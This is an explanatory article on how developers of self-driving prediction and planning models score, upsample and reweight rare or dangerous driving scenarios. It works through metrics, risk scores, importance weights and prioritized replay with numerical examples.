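# Giving priority to rare and dangerous driving scenarios when training and testing self-driving prediction and planning models

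## Why rare and dangerous driving gets extra attention

Self-driving vehicles use machine-learned models to predict where other road users will move and to plan where the vehicle should go. Developers train these models mostly on recordings of real traffic, most of which is uneventful. Many developers therefore upsample rare, difficult or dangerous scenarios, which means showing them to the model more often than they occur in the data. They often test the model mainly on such scenarios too. The natural distribution is the unaltered mix, in which each kind of scenario is as frequent as it is on the road. Its head is the few common kinds that make up most of the data, and its tail is the many kinds that each occur rarely.

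### One scene, two models

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a blog post by the American robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Suppose a self-driving vehicle, called the "ego vehicle", is in the lane the other driver is heading for.

A trajectory prediction model, or predictor, uses the road layout and the recent movements of everyone nearby to predict the paths they are likely to follow over the next few seconds. The model in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo report by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), used 5 seconds of history to forecast the next 11. Because the future is uncertain, it sampled 64 possible futures and condensed them into 12 representative paths, each with a probability. In the freeway scene, a predictor might at first put nearly all the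 probability on the other car staying in its lane. The sooner it shifts some of that probability to a path across all three lanes, the more warning the ego vehicle gets.

The planner chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed along a given route. It can brake, hold its speed or move over, and each choice carries a risk from the traffic behind and beside it. A late prediction leaves the planner little time or space to respond, while a predictor that mistakes every slight drift for a three-lane swerve makes the vehicle brake repeatedly for no reason. Some systems use a single network for both prediction and planning, as Baniodeh and colleagues did when they adapted their predictor to plan.

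### How the models learn

Training examples come from driving logs. Each one pairs a few seconds of history with what happened next, and the time windows can overlap, so a single drive yields many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues drew 541 million from 5.6 million miles. A formula called the loss measures the mismatch between the model's output for each example and the recording. Training uses the gradient of the average loss over a batch of examples to adjust the model's parameters in the direction that lowers that average. Because the loss is averaged, a kind of scene that makes up half the examples also makes up half the terms in the average.

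For a planner, this procedure amounts to imitation learning. The human driver's recorded path serves as the right answer, so nobody has to define good driving. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of learned planners by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes how a planner that strays from expert behaviour can reach situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors that compound into a collision or a departure from the route. Recordings of careful drivers seldom show how to recover from a bad position.

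Reinforcement learning trains the planner with a reward instead of recorded driver actions. The planner tries actions, usually in simulation, and training strengthens those that score well. Developers can therefore penalise crashes directly, but Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) note several difficulties in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. A reward that matches what people expect of a driver is hard to write, collisions are so infrequent that the planner is seldom penalised for them, and seeking out more of them on real roads is unsafe. Both methods therefore have too few dangerous events to learn from.

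Training aims for generalisation, meaning good performance on scenes the model has never met. A model that overfits instead learns the particulars of its training examples and does worse on other scenes. Developers check for overfitting by testing the model on data kept out of training. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, went further and kept its training and test drives in separate geographical regions. This tests whether a model copes with new places, but it is a weaker test of how the model handles new kinds of event, because the mix of driving was similar in both sets.

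### How developers test them

Open-loop testing compares a model's output with a recording. The usual measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between predicted and true positions. Over T moments, with p_t the predicted position and y_t the true one:

ADE = (1/T) × the sum over t of ‖p_t − y_t‖

FDE = ‖p_T − y_T‖

An average error over mostly ordinary driving can hide a complete failure in a rare scene. Two common measures are average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, and final displacement error (FDE), the distance at the last moment. If a model predicts that a car will continue straight ahead but it cuts across three lanes, each about 3.7 metres wide, the FDE is at least 11 metres. If the other 999 scenes in the test each have an error of 1 metre, an 11-metre error raises the mean to only 1.01 metres.

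Predictors that return several paths are usually scored by minimum ADE or FDE, a more lenient measure that counts only the path closest to the true one. A predictor can therefore score well on the swerve even if it gave that path almost no probability. Baniodeh and colleagues also reported a version that penalises this by weighting each path's error by its predicted probability.

In *WOD-E2E*, which presents a Waymo dataset of rare scenarios, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) raise a further objection for planners, that displacement error measures the distance to a single recorded future when several reasonable ones exist. If the human driver braked for a car that cut in and the planner moves into an empty lane instead, the error is large even though nobody is in danger.

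In closed-loop testing the model drives in simulation, so its actions have consequences. Baniodeh and colleagues ran 30-second scenarios in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step the planner made a full plan, carried out only the first tenth of a second of it, and planned again from wherever it now was. A scenario counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision, or progressed much more or much less than the human had. The other road users were a mixture of recorded ones and simulated ones that could respond. That distinction matters, because in a pure replay, as Waymo puts it, the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". (Waymo calls such a replay open-loop simulation, even though the model's own vehicle can move about in it.)

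Evidence on whether open-loop and closed-loop tests agree is mixed. Naumann and colleagues found that displacement error kept falling as the training data grew to 8,192 hours, but the distance the vehicle covered in simulation before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours, at around a kilometre. Their simulation covered only two highway scenarios with little traffic. Baniodeh and colleagues saw open-loop and closed-loop results improve together as they scaled up one simple architecture. They suspect that earlier studies found no such link because those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) supports the sceptical view of displacement error, citing earlier work in which neither ADE nor FDE correlated reliably with closed-loop scores. Displacement error may be adequate for comparing a small and a large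 version of the same planner, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of two different planners would have handled the car cutting in.

### What ordinary driving logs contain

Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo inspected a random sample of their log segments by eye. In about half of them, nothing appeared to be moving except the ego vehicle. Another quarter contained other moving road users, though not necessarily close enough to affect how the ego vehicle drove. That leaves only about a quarter in which other traffic clearly affected the driving. These fractions are rough because they come from visual inspection and the paper gives no sample size.

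Manoeuvre counts are just as lopsided. The roughly 8,000 hours of driving that Naumann and colleagues assembled from more than ten countries are 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports that straight driving and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset.

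Very little driving is out of the ordinary. Xu and colleagues used automatic criteria to search 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for eleven categories of scenario, including construction zones, debris on the road and cut-ins. Only 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, met the criteria. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,000 miles, which is 0.03% of the total.

Public datasets often contain more interaction than ordinary driving does because their makers choose which scenes to include. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Waymo Open Motion Dataset was built by searching a far larger collection for scenes such as merges, unprotected turns and close encounters, because vehicles usually just drive straight at a constant speed. But vehicles can interact without coming near a collision, and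 Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, judged most scenes in the dataset benign.

All these percentages depend on how each source defined "rare". *SAIL* (2026), a paper on trajectory prediction, argues that the field has no consistent definition of a long-tail trajectory, and that most studies equate it with scarce data or high prediction error and neglect collision risk.

### Two reasons for giving extremes priority

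Adding more common scenes soon does little to improve a model. Bronstein and colleagues found that a planner trained on a random 10% of their data performed about as well as one trained on all of it. Naumann and colleagues extrapolated from their largest training set and estimated that improving final displacement error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Model size explains part of this slowdown. A larger network needed around 3,000 hours to reach the error that the smaller one had reached with 8,192, so diminishing returns do not prove that the data held no more useful information.

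Errors are larger, however, for manoeuvres that are rare in the data. At 8,192 hours, the smaller network's final error was 0.88 metres when keeping its lane, 1.54 when changing lanes and 1.73 when turning. Scarcity may not explain the whole gap, since turns and lane changes may also be harder to predict. In a side experiment, Naumann and colleagues added cameras facing left and right. The overall error hardly changed, although on one training set lane changes and turns improved by 4 to 5%. The average barely reflected this improvement because lane keeping made up so much of the test.

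The other reason is that ordinary driving produces too few failures to measure how safe a planner is. If one planner crashes in one scenario out of 100,000 and another crashes half as often, their expected numbers of crashes on 20,000 randomly drawn scenarios are 0.2 and 0.1. Both will most likely finish with none, so the test can't tell them apart. Detecting the difference through ordinary driving would be impractical, since it would take hundreds of millions of miles by one common estimate. Testing on dangerous scenarios produces more failures to count, but the resulting failure rate is not the rate at which the planner would crash on the road.

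These reasons justify different practices. Upsampling rare and dangerous scenarios in training changes the model, while testing on scenarios chosen for their difficulty changes only what developers can see of it. A company could do either without the other, and evidence that danger-heavy tests expose more failures does not prove that danger-heavy training removes those failures.

### The curse of rarity

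Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute both problems to the "curse of rarity": the events of interest are so improbable, in a space of very many variables, that most available data contain very little information about them. A situation can turn dangerous in many ways, depending on the weather, the road layout and the habits of other drivers, and each of these ways is rare. Liu and Feng prefer their term to the looser "long tail" because, they argue, the rarity of the events causes the problem whether or not the distribution has a long tail.

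Their mathematical argument concerns the gradient. Divide all driving into ordinary events and critical ones, let p be the probability of a critical event, and suppose that the ordinary events contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Individually they still push the parameters this way and that, and the pushes cancel only over a great many samples. Compare the usual gradient estimate, from n random samples, with an estimate from the same samples that sets every ordinary contribution to zero. Both are correct on average. If, in addition, the squared size of a sample's contribution does not depend on whether the event is critical, then:

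variance of the usual estimate ≥ (1/p) × variance of the critical-only estimate

For an event that occurs once in a million samples, the usual estimate is at least a million times more variable. Liu and Feng define rarity r as −log₁₀ p, where p is the event's probability, so this factor is 10ʳ and grows exponentially with rarity. With batches of 512 examples, the size Baniodeh and colleagues used, such an event would appear in about one of every 2,000 batches. Discarding the ordinary samples removes their noise but does not add critical ones. To get more of those, a developer has to find them, generate them or draw them more often.

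How far the theorem applies to driving models depends on its assumptions, which Liu and Feng present as approximations. The first assumption fits their own example, in which simulated vehicles learn to provoke crashes to test a planner, because quiet traffic teaches those vehicles nothing about provoking crashes. It fits less well for a planner that learns by imitation, since quiet traffic teaches that planner to hold its lane and stop at red lights. The theorem therefore doesn't justify discarding ordinary data, although it explains why they contain so little information about danger.

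The curse of rarity gets worse as a planner becomes safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from. Liu and Feng (2022) add, in an earlier version of the paper titled *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, that crashes alone make poor training material. The critical set should also include near misses, so that training has both penalties and rewards.

Liu and Feng propose three remedies: obtaining more rare-event data and using it better, building models that generalise and reason better from the data they have, and preventing dangerous situations from arising, for example through formal safety rules or roadside sensors. They acknowledge that theory to guide the use of rare events is still lacking, so developers have to find out by experiment how giving these events extra weight affects their models.

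Giving extreme scenarios more weight in training may improve a model's behaviour in scenarios it has never met, or only in scenarios like the ones its developers chose. Suppose a developer upsamples cut-ins and the planner then collides less often in other cut-ins from the same logs. The planner may have learned to respond to any sudden intrusion into its path, or it may have learned only what cut-ins look like in those logs and be no better prepared for a ladder falling off a truck. Stoler and colleagues instead trained predictors on more ordinary scenes and tested them on extreme ones they had held back.

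## How scenarios are scored as rare, difficult or dangerous

To upsample extreme scenarios, developers first have to find them among millions of recordings, too many for people to watch. They usually rank scenarios by a selection score, a number that indicates how rare, difficult or dangerous each one is. These properties often occur together, but a scenario can have any one of them without the other two.

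Ranking scenarios by rarity, difficulty or danger alone leaves out important ones, as *SAIL* points out, because a scenario can have one of these properties without the others. A combine harvester moving along an empty road at a steady speed is rare, but its path is easy to predict and it threatens nobody. A car waiting at a quiet junction without indicating is neither rare nor dangerous, but a predictor has little evidence of which way it will turn. Tailgating on a busy motorway is dangerous, but it is common, and easy to predict while both cars keep their speed.

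Difficulty also depends on the task. A scene is difficult for a predictor if the forecast is wrong, and for a planner if the planner is likely to crash. The harvester's motion is easy to forecast, but a planner stuck behind it has to decide whether to overtake.

### The error of a simple forecast

One way to find scenes that are hard to predict is to make a crude prediction and measure its error. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021) did this in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's position and velocity from noisy measurements. The filter extends the latest motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the score is the distance between the forecast and actual positions. Most road users carry on as they were, so most scores are low. In a pedestrian dataset, one high score comes from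 a person who turns right to avoid a group standing in the way.

The score takes little computation and needs only recorded positions. If a car doing 10 m/s brakes steadily to a halt over 4 seconds, it travels 20 metres while the filter predicts 40, so the score is 20 metres. But a car that follows a bend of 50 metres' radius at 10 m/s scores almost 16 metres over the same 4 seconds, although a predictor with a map would expect it to follow the road. Two cars that drive straight across a junction at constant speed both score zero, however narrowly they miss each other.

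A better forecaster removes the problem with bends. *SAIL* uses the final error of Trajectron++, an established predictor, and counts only the closest of several predicted paths. But the ranking then reflects that model's weaknesses, and another model may predict the same scenes accurately, as Rao, Liao and colleagues object in *AMD* (2025). *CRITERIA* (2023), a proposal for testing predictors, averages the final error of all the models being compared. This reduces the effect of any one model's weaknesses, but the list of hard scenarios changes whenever someone adds a model.

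Ding and Zhao (2024), in *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models*, wanted a score that involved no predictor at all. They summarised each trajectory by the speeds and accelerations of the vehicle, of the three vehicles ahead of it and of the remaining traffic on average, together with the gaps between them. A normalising flow, a type of neural network that estimates how probable a set of values is, then learned which combinations were common. Ding and Zhao trained one flow on the 3 seconds of history, x, and another on the whole 8 seconds, z. A low log p(x) means a rare history and a low log p(z) a rare trajectory. For difficulty they combined the two:

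hardness score = log p(z) − λ log p(x)

Here λ is an adjustable weight, and lower scores mean harder cases. The score is lowest when the history looks ordinary but the whole trajectory does not. If λ were 1 and both estimates were exact, the score would be the log probability of the future given the past. By this measure, a vehicle that behaves oddly from the start is rare but not necessarily hard, because the predictor's input already includes some of the odd behavior.

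The 5% of trajectories that the method ranked most critical included sudden braking and abandoned lane changes, and existing predictors made errors up to 108% larger on them than on average. The test used only 2,000 trajectories from two American freeways. Labelling trajectories by hand was not feasible, so Ding and Zhao had no independent record of which ones were truly critical and used the error of a Kalman filter as their reference.

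*Hard Cases Detection in Motion Prediction by Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2024) instead used GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate the difficulty of 451 scenes from the nuScenes dataset on a scale from 1 to 10. More than half received 6 or above, and fewer than 15% received less than 3. The paper takes this as a sign that nuScenes contains many challenging scenes, although Wagner and colleagues found that about 90% of its manoeuvres are straight driving or regular turns. Because the ratings have no physical unit, it is unclear whether the scenes are difficult or GPT-4V tends to give high scores.

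### Time to collision and required braking

Danger has more direct measures. Time to collision is how long two road users have before they touch if neither changes speed or direction. Required deceleration is the steady braking that the one behind needs in order to avoid contact. For two cars in the same lane:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

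Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 20 metres behind a car travelling at 5 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 20/10 = 2 seconds and the required deceleration is 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s². Braking at that rate, the car behind takes 4 seconds to slow to 5 m/s. It covers 40 metres in that time while the car in front covers 20, so the gap reaches zero just as their speeds match.

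Time to collision and required deceleration can rank scenes differently. If a car travelling at 35 m/s is 60 metres behind one travelling at 5 m/s, the time to collision is still 2 seconds, but the required deceleration is 7.5 m/s², close to the limit for a car on a dry road. Neither measure detects tailgating at equal speeds, because the gap is not closing. Time headway, the gap divided by the speed of the car behind, does detect it. For example, a 10-metre gap at 30 m/s gives a headway of a third of a second.

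Since road users also meet at an angle, *SAIL* uses a two-dimensional formula. Let Δc and Δv be the position and velocity of another road user relative to the one under study. The risk is the largest value, over all moments and all other road users, of:

max(0, −Δc · Δv) / ‖Δc‖²

This is the closing speed divided by the distance, or the inverse of time to collision, so larger values mean more danger. A time to collision of 2 seconds becomes 0.5 per second. But the formula does not check whether the two paths cross. Two cars that pass safely in opposite directions, each at 15 m/s and with their centres 3.7 metres apart sideways, reach about 4 per second, which is equivalent to a time to collision of a quarter of a second. As written, the formula therefore ranks ordinary oncoming traffic as far more dangerous than a car 2 seconds from a collision.

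Such details may explain why two studies disagree about whether dangerous scenes are harder to predict. Rao and colleagues selected the 1% of nuScenes trajectories with the lowest time to collision. Their predictor's final error over 6 seconds, counting only the closest of its predicted paths, was 0.72 metres on those trajectories and 0.88 metres on the whole test set, so the riskiest were slightly easier. In *SAIL*, by an overlapping team, the corresponding errors were 1.50 and 0.88 metres, so the riskiest were harder. The two predictors did equally well on the full set, so the papers probably ranked different trajectories as the riskiest. Even in *SAIL*, errors did not rise steadily with risk. They were larger on the riskiest 2% than on the riskiest 1% at every horizon from 1 to 6 seconds, which the paper suggests may be because the top 1% includes steady close following.

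Abrupt movement seems a more reliable sign that a scene is hard to predict. *SAIL* scores abruptness as a weighted sum of the highest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the highest yaw rate (how fast the vehicle is turning). Rao and colleagues sorted vehicles by manoeuvre and found a final prediction error over 6 seconds of 1.41 metres for sharp lane changes, compared with 0.78 metres for normal driving. Neither approach covers danger that arises while all road users are moving smoothly.

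### Danger that early braking concealed

When a driver reacts early to a hazard, the recording shows little sign of danger. Suppose a driver doing 15 m/s is 60 metres behind a car doing 5 m/s and starts braking gently, at 1 m/s². The time to collision never falls below about 4.5 seconds, so the scene looks harmless. If the driver had been looking at a phone and had not braked, the cars would have collided after 6 seconds.

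Stoler and colleagues designed their SafeShift score to find such scenes. It gives each road user an individual score, based on features such as speed, jerk and how unusual the path is, and a social score for every pairing with another road user, based on time to collision, required deceleration, headway and similar measures. Where a low value means danger, SafeShift uses the inverse. It takes the highest value that each feature reaches during the scene, multiplies it by a fixed weight from earlier research, and adds up the results:

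score of road user i = individual score of i + the sum, over every other road user j, of the social score of i and j

The counterfactual part, which covers what might have happened, has four steps:

1. Use the opening part of the recording, the history that a predictor would see, to work out which lanes the road user is following.
2. Extend the movement along those lanes at constant speed, as if the driver were distracted. A road user who is not in a lane, such as a pedestrian, continues in a straight line.
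3. Score this imagined path against the real paths of everyone else.
4. Score the recorded path as well, and keep the higher of the two scores.

In the braking example, the imagined path runs into the slower car, so the scene gets a high score. The calculation keeps everyone else's real path, so it removes only one road user's reaction at a time. The scene's score is a weighted sum over the road users, with more weight for those close to the ones whose movements the predictor has to forecast. SafeShift then adjusts the sum for the number of road users, so that scenes do not score highest just because they are crowded.

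The method can falsely flag routine braking as a near miss, because a driver who stops behind a queue at a red light would also have hit something if they had kept a constant speed.

To check the score, Stoler and colleagues used it to split about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They held back the top-scoring fifth for testing and divided the rest between training and validation. For comparison, they also split the scenes at random and by a published method that clusters scenes by features such as lane shape. Their collision rate is the average number of other road users' recorded paths that a predicted path hits. The table gives this rate for MTR, which was then the best predictor on the dataset's public leaderboard, and for the recorded paths themselves.

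| How the test scenes were chosen | MTR, validation | MTR, test | Recorded paths, validation | Recorded paths, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| By cluster | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Top fifth by SafeShift score | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

Only the SafeShift split produced a test set with far more collisions than the validation set. A simpler predictor showed the same pattern, with its collision rate rising from 0.042 in validation to 0.099 in testing. MTR's average displacement error hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.74 metres, but in tighter scenes the same error more often puts a predicted path through another road user's. The result was to some extent inevitable, since the score depends heavily on how close road users come to each other.

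The result also doesn't show that MTR did worse because its training data had no top-scoring scenes. Its rates of 0.044 on four-fifths of the scenes and 0.100 on the remaining fifth give an overall average of 0.055. That is no worse than its 0.061 under the random split, when its training data did include such scenes. The comparison is rough, because the published rates are averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but it suggests that the scenes themselves account for most of the rise.

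The basic scoring raised MTR's collision rate more than the counterfactual steps did. When Stoler and colleagues ranked scenes by the recorded paths alone, the rate already rose from 0.041 to 0.088.

### Waymo's learned difficulty score

Bronstein and colleagues trained a model to estimate how likely a planner is to fail in a scenario, and used that estimate as a difficulty score. The training data came from Waymo's routine tests, in which planners under development drive in simulations of recorded scenes. The team labelled each simulation 1 if it ended in a collision or near miss attributable to the planner, and 0 otherwise. The model learned to predict that label from the recording alone.

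The model takes two top-down images of the scene, one showing the ego vehicle's path and the other showing the road layout and everyone else's paths. A neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. This network is trained contrastively, to tell whether two images come from the same scene. Doing that well presumably requires it to capture how a vehicle's path fits its surroundings. A second, small network, trained on 5,600 positive examples and 80,000 negative ones, turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), another Waymo paper that uses the model, says people labelled the examples.

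The score is not calibrated, so 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of failure. Positives were far rarer in Waymo's simulations than in the training examples, where the team raised their share to 6.5% by discarding the great majority of the negatives. Correcting for this would have been numerically unstable. Because only the order of the scores is meaningful, Bronstein and colleagues divided their data into ten equal groups by score. The average score was 0.013 in the lowest group and 0.573 in the highest, and only about 0.5% of scenes scored above 0.85.

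Scoring a scene takes much less compute than simulating it, so Waymo could apply the score to millions of recordings. The labels came from several planners in different regions, which should make the score less dependent on any one planner's weaknesses. A planner with a substantially different design also crashed more often in higher-scoring scenes. It tended to leave the road or its route more often in those scenes too, although the labels covered only collisions and near misses.

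The labels ignore severity, so a scrape counts as much as a fatal crash. They also leave out traffic violations and discomfort, as Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge. A dangerous scenario that every development planner handled well would get a low score even if a new planner could not handle it. *Imitation Is Not Enough* also uses the score as a stand-in for rarity, on the grounds that challenging scenes are generally less frequent. A scene that is rare but not challenging, such as the harvester on the empty road, would not stand out by that measure.

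### Crowded scenes and combined scores

*Den-TP* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest score, the number of road users in the scene. In Argoverse 1, a public dataset of more than 320,000 scenarios, fewer than 2.5% contain over 60 road users, and the error of the existing predictor HiVT rises steadily with the number. The count works the same way on any dataset, which makes comparisons easy. *Den-TP* acknowledges that it does not fully capture how complex a scene is. For example, a scene with sixty cars queuing at a red light scores higher than one with a child running into an otherwise empty street.

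Several measures together cover more than one does, but a developer has to decide how to combine them. SafeShift adds its measures into one score, so the result depends on the weights, and a scene that is extreme in one respect can score lower than one that is moderate in many. Rao and colleagues kept prediction error, time to collision and type of manoeuvre separate and tested their predictor on a separate tail for each. *SAIL* also keeps its scores separate and uses them in training. Separate scores preserve the different kinds of extreme, but the developer then has to choose how much of each kind to show the model.

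### Noise, doubtful labels and hopeless cases

A high score can also come from a mistake in the data. If tracking software working at ten frames a second misplaces a parked car by 10 centimetres in a single frame, the car's acceleration, calculated directly from the positions, peaks at 20 m/s², twice that of gravity, and its jerk at 300 m/s³. Smoothing reduces such spikes, but a score that keeps only the highest value in the recording is especially sensitive to any that remain. In SafeShift's results, the recorded paths in the top-scoring fifth of scenes "collided" at a rate of 0.017, against 0.005 in the validation scenes. Few of these collisions are likely to be real crashes, so the score probably picks out scenes with imprecise tracks as well as dangerous ones.

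Learned scores can inherit errors from their labels. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to label dangerous situations. Records of real accidents lack basic information such as the vehicles' speeds and dimensions, so the paper uses a synthetic accident dataset. It derives one of its two sets of labels from established danger measures and accepts that some of these labels are wrong. Simulation can also mislabel scenes. If the surrounding traffic only replays its recorded movements, a planner that brakes earlier than the original driver may be hit from behind by a car whose real driver would have slowed down. Waymo's rule of counting only crashes attributable to the planner should exclude many of these cases.

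Some scenes score highly because no predictor or planner could have done well in them. Makansi and colleagues show a pedestrian who unexpectedly turns back and goes left, and conclude that neither their own predictor nor others can model such behaviour. A planner faces a similar problem when a person steps out 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Stopping in time would require a deceleration of 22.5 m/s², almost three times what the brakes can deliver. The planner could at most learn to approach more slowly, and only if something in the scene gave a warning.

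Discarding the scenarios with the highest scores would remove many such cases, but also the worst real dangers. Human review, which Waymo used in its search for rare scenarios, is slower but lets reviewers tell the two apart.

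## How upsampling and weighting change what a model learns

Once scenarios have scores, a developer can draw the high-scoring ones more often during training. This changes the quantity that training minimises, but importance weights can reverse that change.

### The objective before and after upsampling

Let p(x) be the natural probability of scenario x, and let ℓ(θ, x) be the loss on that scenario for a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss under the natural distribution:

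L_p(θ) = the sum over x of p(x) × ℓ(θ, x)

A developer who upsamples draws scenarios from a tilted distribution q instead, so training minimises:

L_q(θ) = the sum over x of q(x) × ℓ(θ, x)

In general, different values of θ minimise the two. Multiplying each loss by the importance weight p(x)/q(x) restores the original objective, because q cancels:

the sum over x of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × ℓ(θ, x)

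= the sum over x of p(x) × ℓ(θ, x) = L_p(θ)

The cancellation requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is, so weighting cannot correct for the loss of a kind of scenario that a developer has discarded entirely.

Suppose hard scenes make up 1% of the data and a developer upsamples them to 20%. A batch of 256 scenes then contains about 51 hard ones instead of 2.6. The weights that correct for this are 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 for a hard scene and 0.99/0.80 = 1.24 for an ordinary one. With these weights, the 51 hard scenes count as much as 2.6 at full weight, so their average contribution to the gradient is the same as before upsampling.

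Corrected upsampling is still useful because it reduces noise. Under natural sampling, about one batch in 13 contains no hard scenes, and the rest have only a few from which to estimate the hard scenes' gradient. With 51 hard scenes per batch, the variance of that estimate falls to a twentieth or less. The ordinary scenes' gradient becomes noisier, since it is estimated from 205 scenes instead of 253. But upsampling doesn't add new recordings. If the logs contain 1,000 hard scenes, each one appears about once every 20 batches instead of every 390, which makes it easier for the model to memorise them.

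Without the correction, each hard scene counts about 25 times as much as an ordinary one. A developer could reach the same objective by sampling naturally and multiplying the loss by 20 for hard scenes and by 0.81 for ordinary ones. The two methods agree on average, but *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) explains why drawing more hard examples works better than multiplying their losses. Multiplication still estimates the gradient for hard tasks from few samples, so the estimate is least accurate for the tasks that most need accuracy.

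### When a model has to compromise

The effect on what a model learns is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter. Imagine a crude planner that slows down by the same amount, c metres per second, in every scene. The right amount is 0 in ordinary scenes and 10 in hard ones. If hard scenes make up a share h of the training examples, the average squared error is:

(1 − h) × c² + h × (10 − c)²

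This is smallest at c = 10h. The planner therefore learns c = 0.1 from the natural distribution and c = 2 after upsampling to 20%. With the correcting weights, it learns c = 0.1 again.

Braking by 2 m/s lowers the average squared error on the upsampled mix from 19.6 to 16. On natural driving, it raises the error from 0.99 to 4.6, because the planner now brakes needlessly in 99 scenes out of 100 and still slows by 8 m/s too little in the other one.

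A model that can distinguish the two kinds of scene can output 0 in one and 10 in the other instead of a single value in between. This brings the loss to zero under any mix that contains both. Upsampling can then change how quickly the model reaches that solution, but not the solution itself.

Driving models fall between these cases, because they can recognise some hard scenes in advance but not others. Suppose that 1% of cars that drift slightly towards the lane line go on to cut in. If a developer upsamples all drifting cars, the proportion that cut in stays at 1%, and so does the correct forecast. If the developer instead upsamples only the cars that did cut in, until they make up 20% of the drifting cars, the model learns to forecast a 20% chance. This upsampling multiplies the odds of a cut-in by about 25, so when stronger evidence puts the true chance at 50%, the model forecasts 96%.

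Such a predictor forecasts cut-ins more often but is no better at identifying which cars will cut in. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) shows this for logistic regression, a simple method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In its simulation, reweighting the loss mostly shifted the model's baseline and hardly changed how it combined the evidence.

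Many selection scores, including Kalman filter error and Waymo's difficulty score, depend partly on what happened after the moment of prediction. If developers upsample by such a score without correcting for it, the predictor can overestimate the probability of rare outcomes. They may tolerate this bias, since missing a cut-in is worse than braking unnecessarily, but the upsampling factor then also determines how many false alarms they accept.

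### Ways of choosing the mix

The simplest method fixes the mix of training examples before training starts. Bronstein and colleagues grouped scenarios into ten buckets by difficulty and gave each bucket its own sampling probability. They did this because sampling individual scenarios was inefficient, as the dataset was too large for memory and was stored in many files. In one version, each bucket's probability was proportional to the range of its scores. The scores in the top bucket ran from 0.407 to 0.939, so it supplied more than half of the training examples.

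Another version changed the mix during training. The weight of bucket k at step t was:

(1 − d_k) × r^t + d_k

Here d_k is the bucket's average difficulty score and r is 0.999975. At the start every bucket has a weight of 1. As r^t shrinks, each weight approaches d_k, and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. The published settings give these shares of the training examples:

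| Bucket | Fixed mix | Schedule, start | Schedule, step 100,000 | Schedule, step 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 2% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Fifth tenth | 3% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Hardest tenth | 57% | 10% | 26% | 34% |

Both versions rely on a score from other planners. Loss-driven sampling uses the errors of the model in training, so the mix follows whatever that model currently finds hard. The best-known version comes from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, who trained agents to play Atari video games. Their agents stored past moves and learned from them repeatedly. The priority u_i of a stored move was the size of the agent's error in estimating its value, and with N moves in memory:

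probability of drawing move i: P(i) = u_i^α / the sum over k of u_k^α

correcting weight: w_i = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

With α = 0, every move is equally likely to be sampled. With α = 0.6, one of the paper's settings, a move with ten times the error is sampled about four times as often. The exponent β controls how much the weights correct for this uneven sampling. At β = 0 there is no correction, and at β = 1 they are full importance weights, since 1/N is the probability of drawing each move under uniform sampling. In the braking example, the planner learns a value of 2 with β = 0, 0.48 with β = 0.5 and 0.1 with β = 1.

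Schaul and colleagues raised β gradually to 1 because they reasoned that bias matters most near the end of training. They also explain that an agent that replayed only the moves with the largest errors would overfit to a small set of moves, replay some whose errors came from random noise, and might never revisit a move that had a small error the first time. Their method beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same formula, including the β correction, to train language models.

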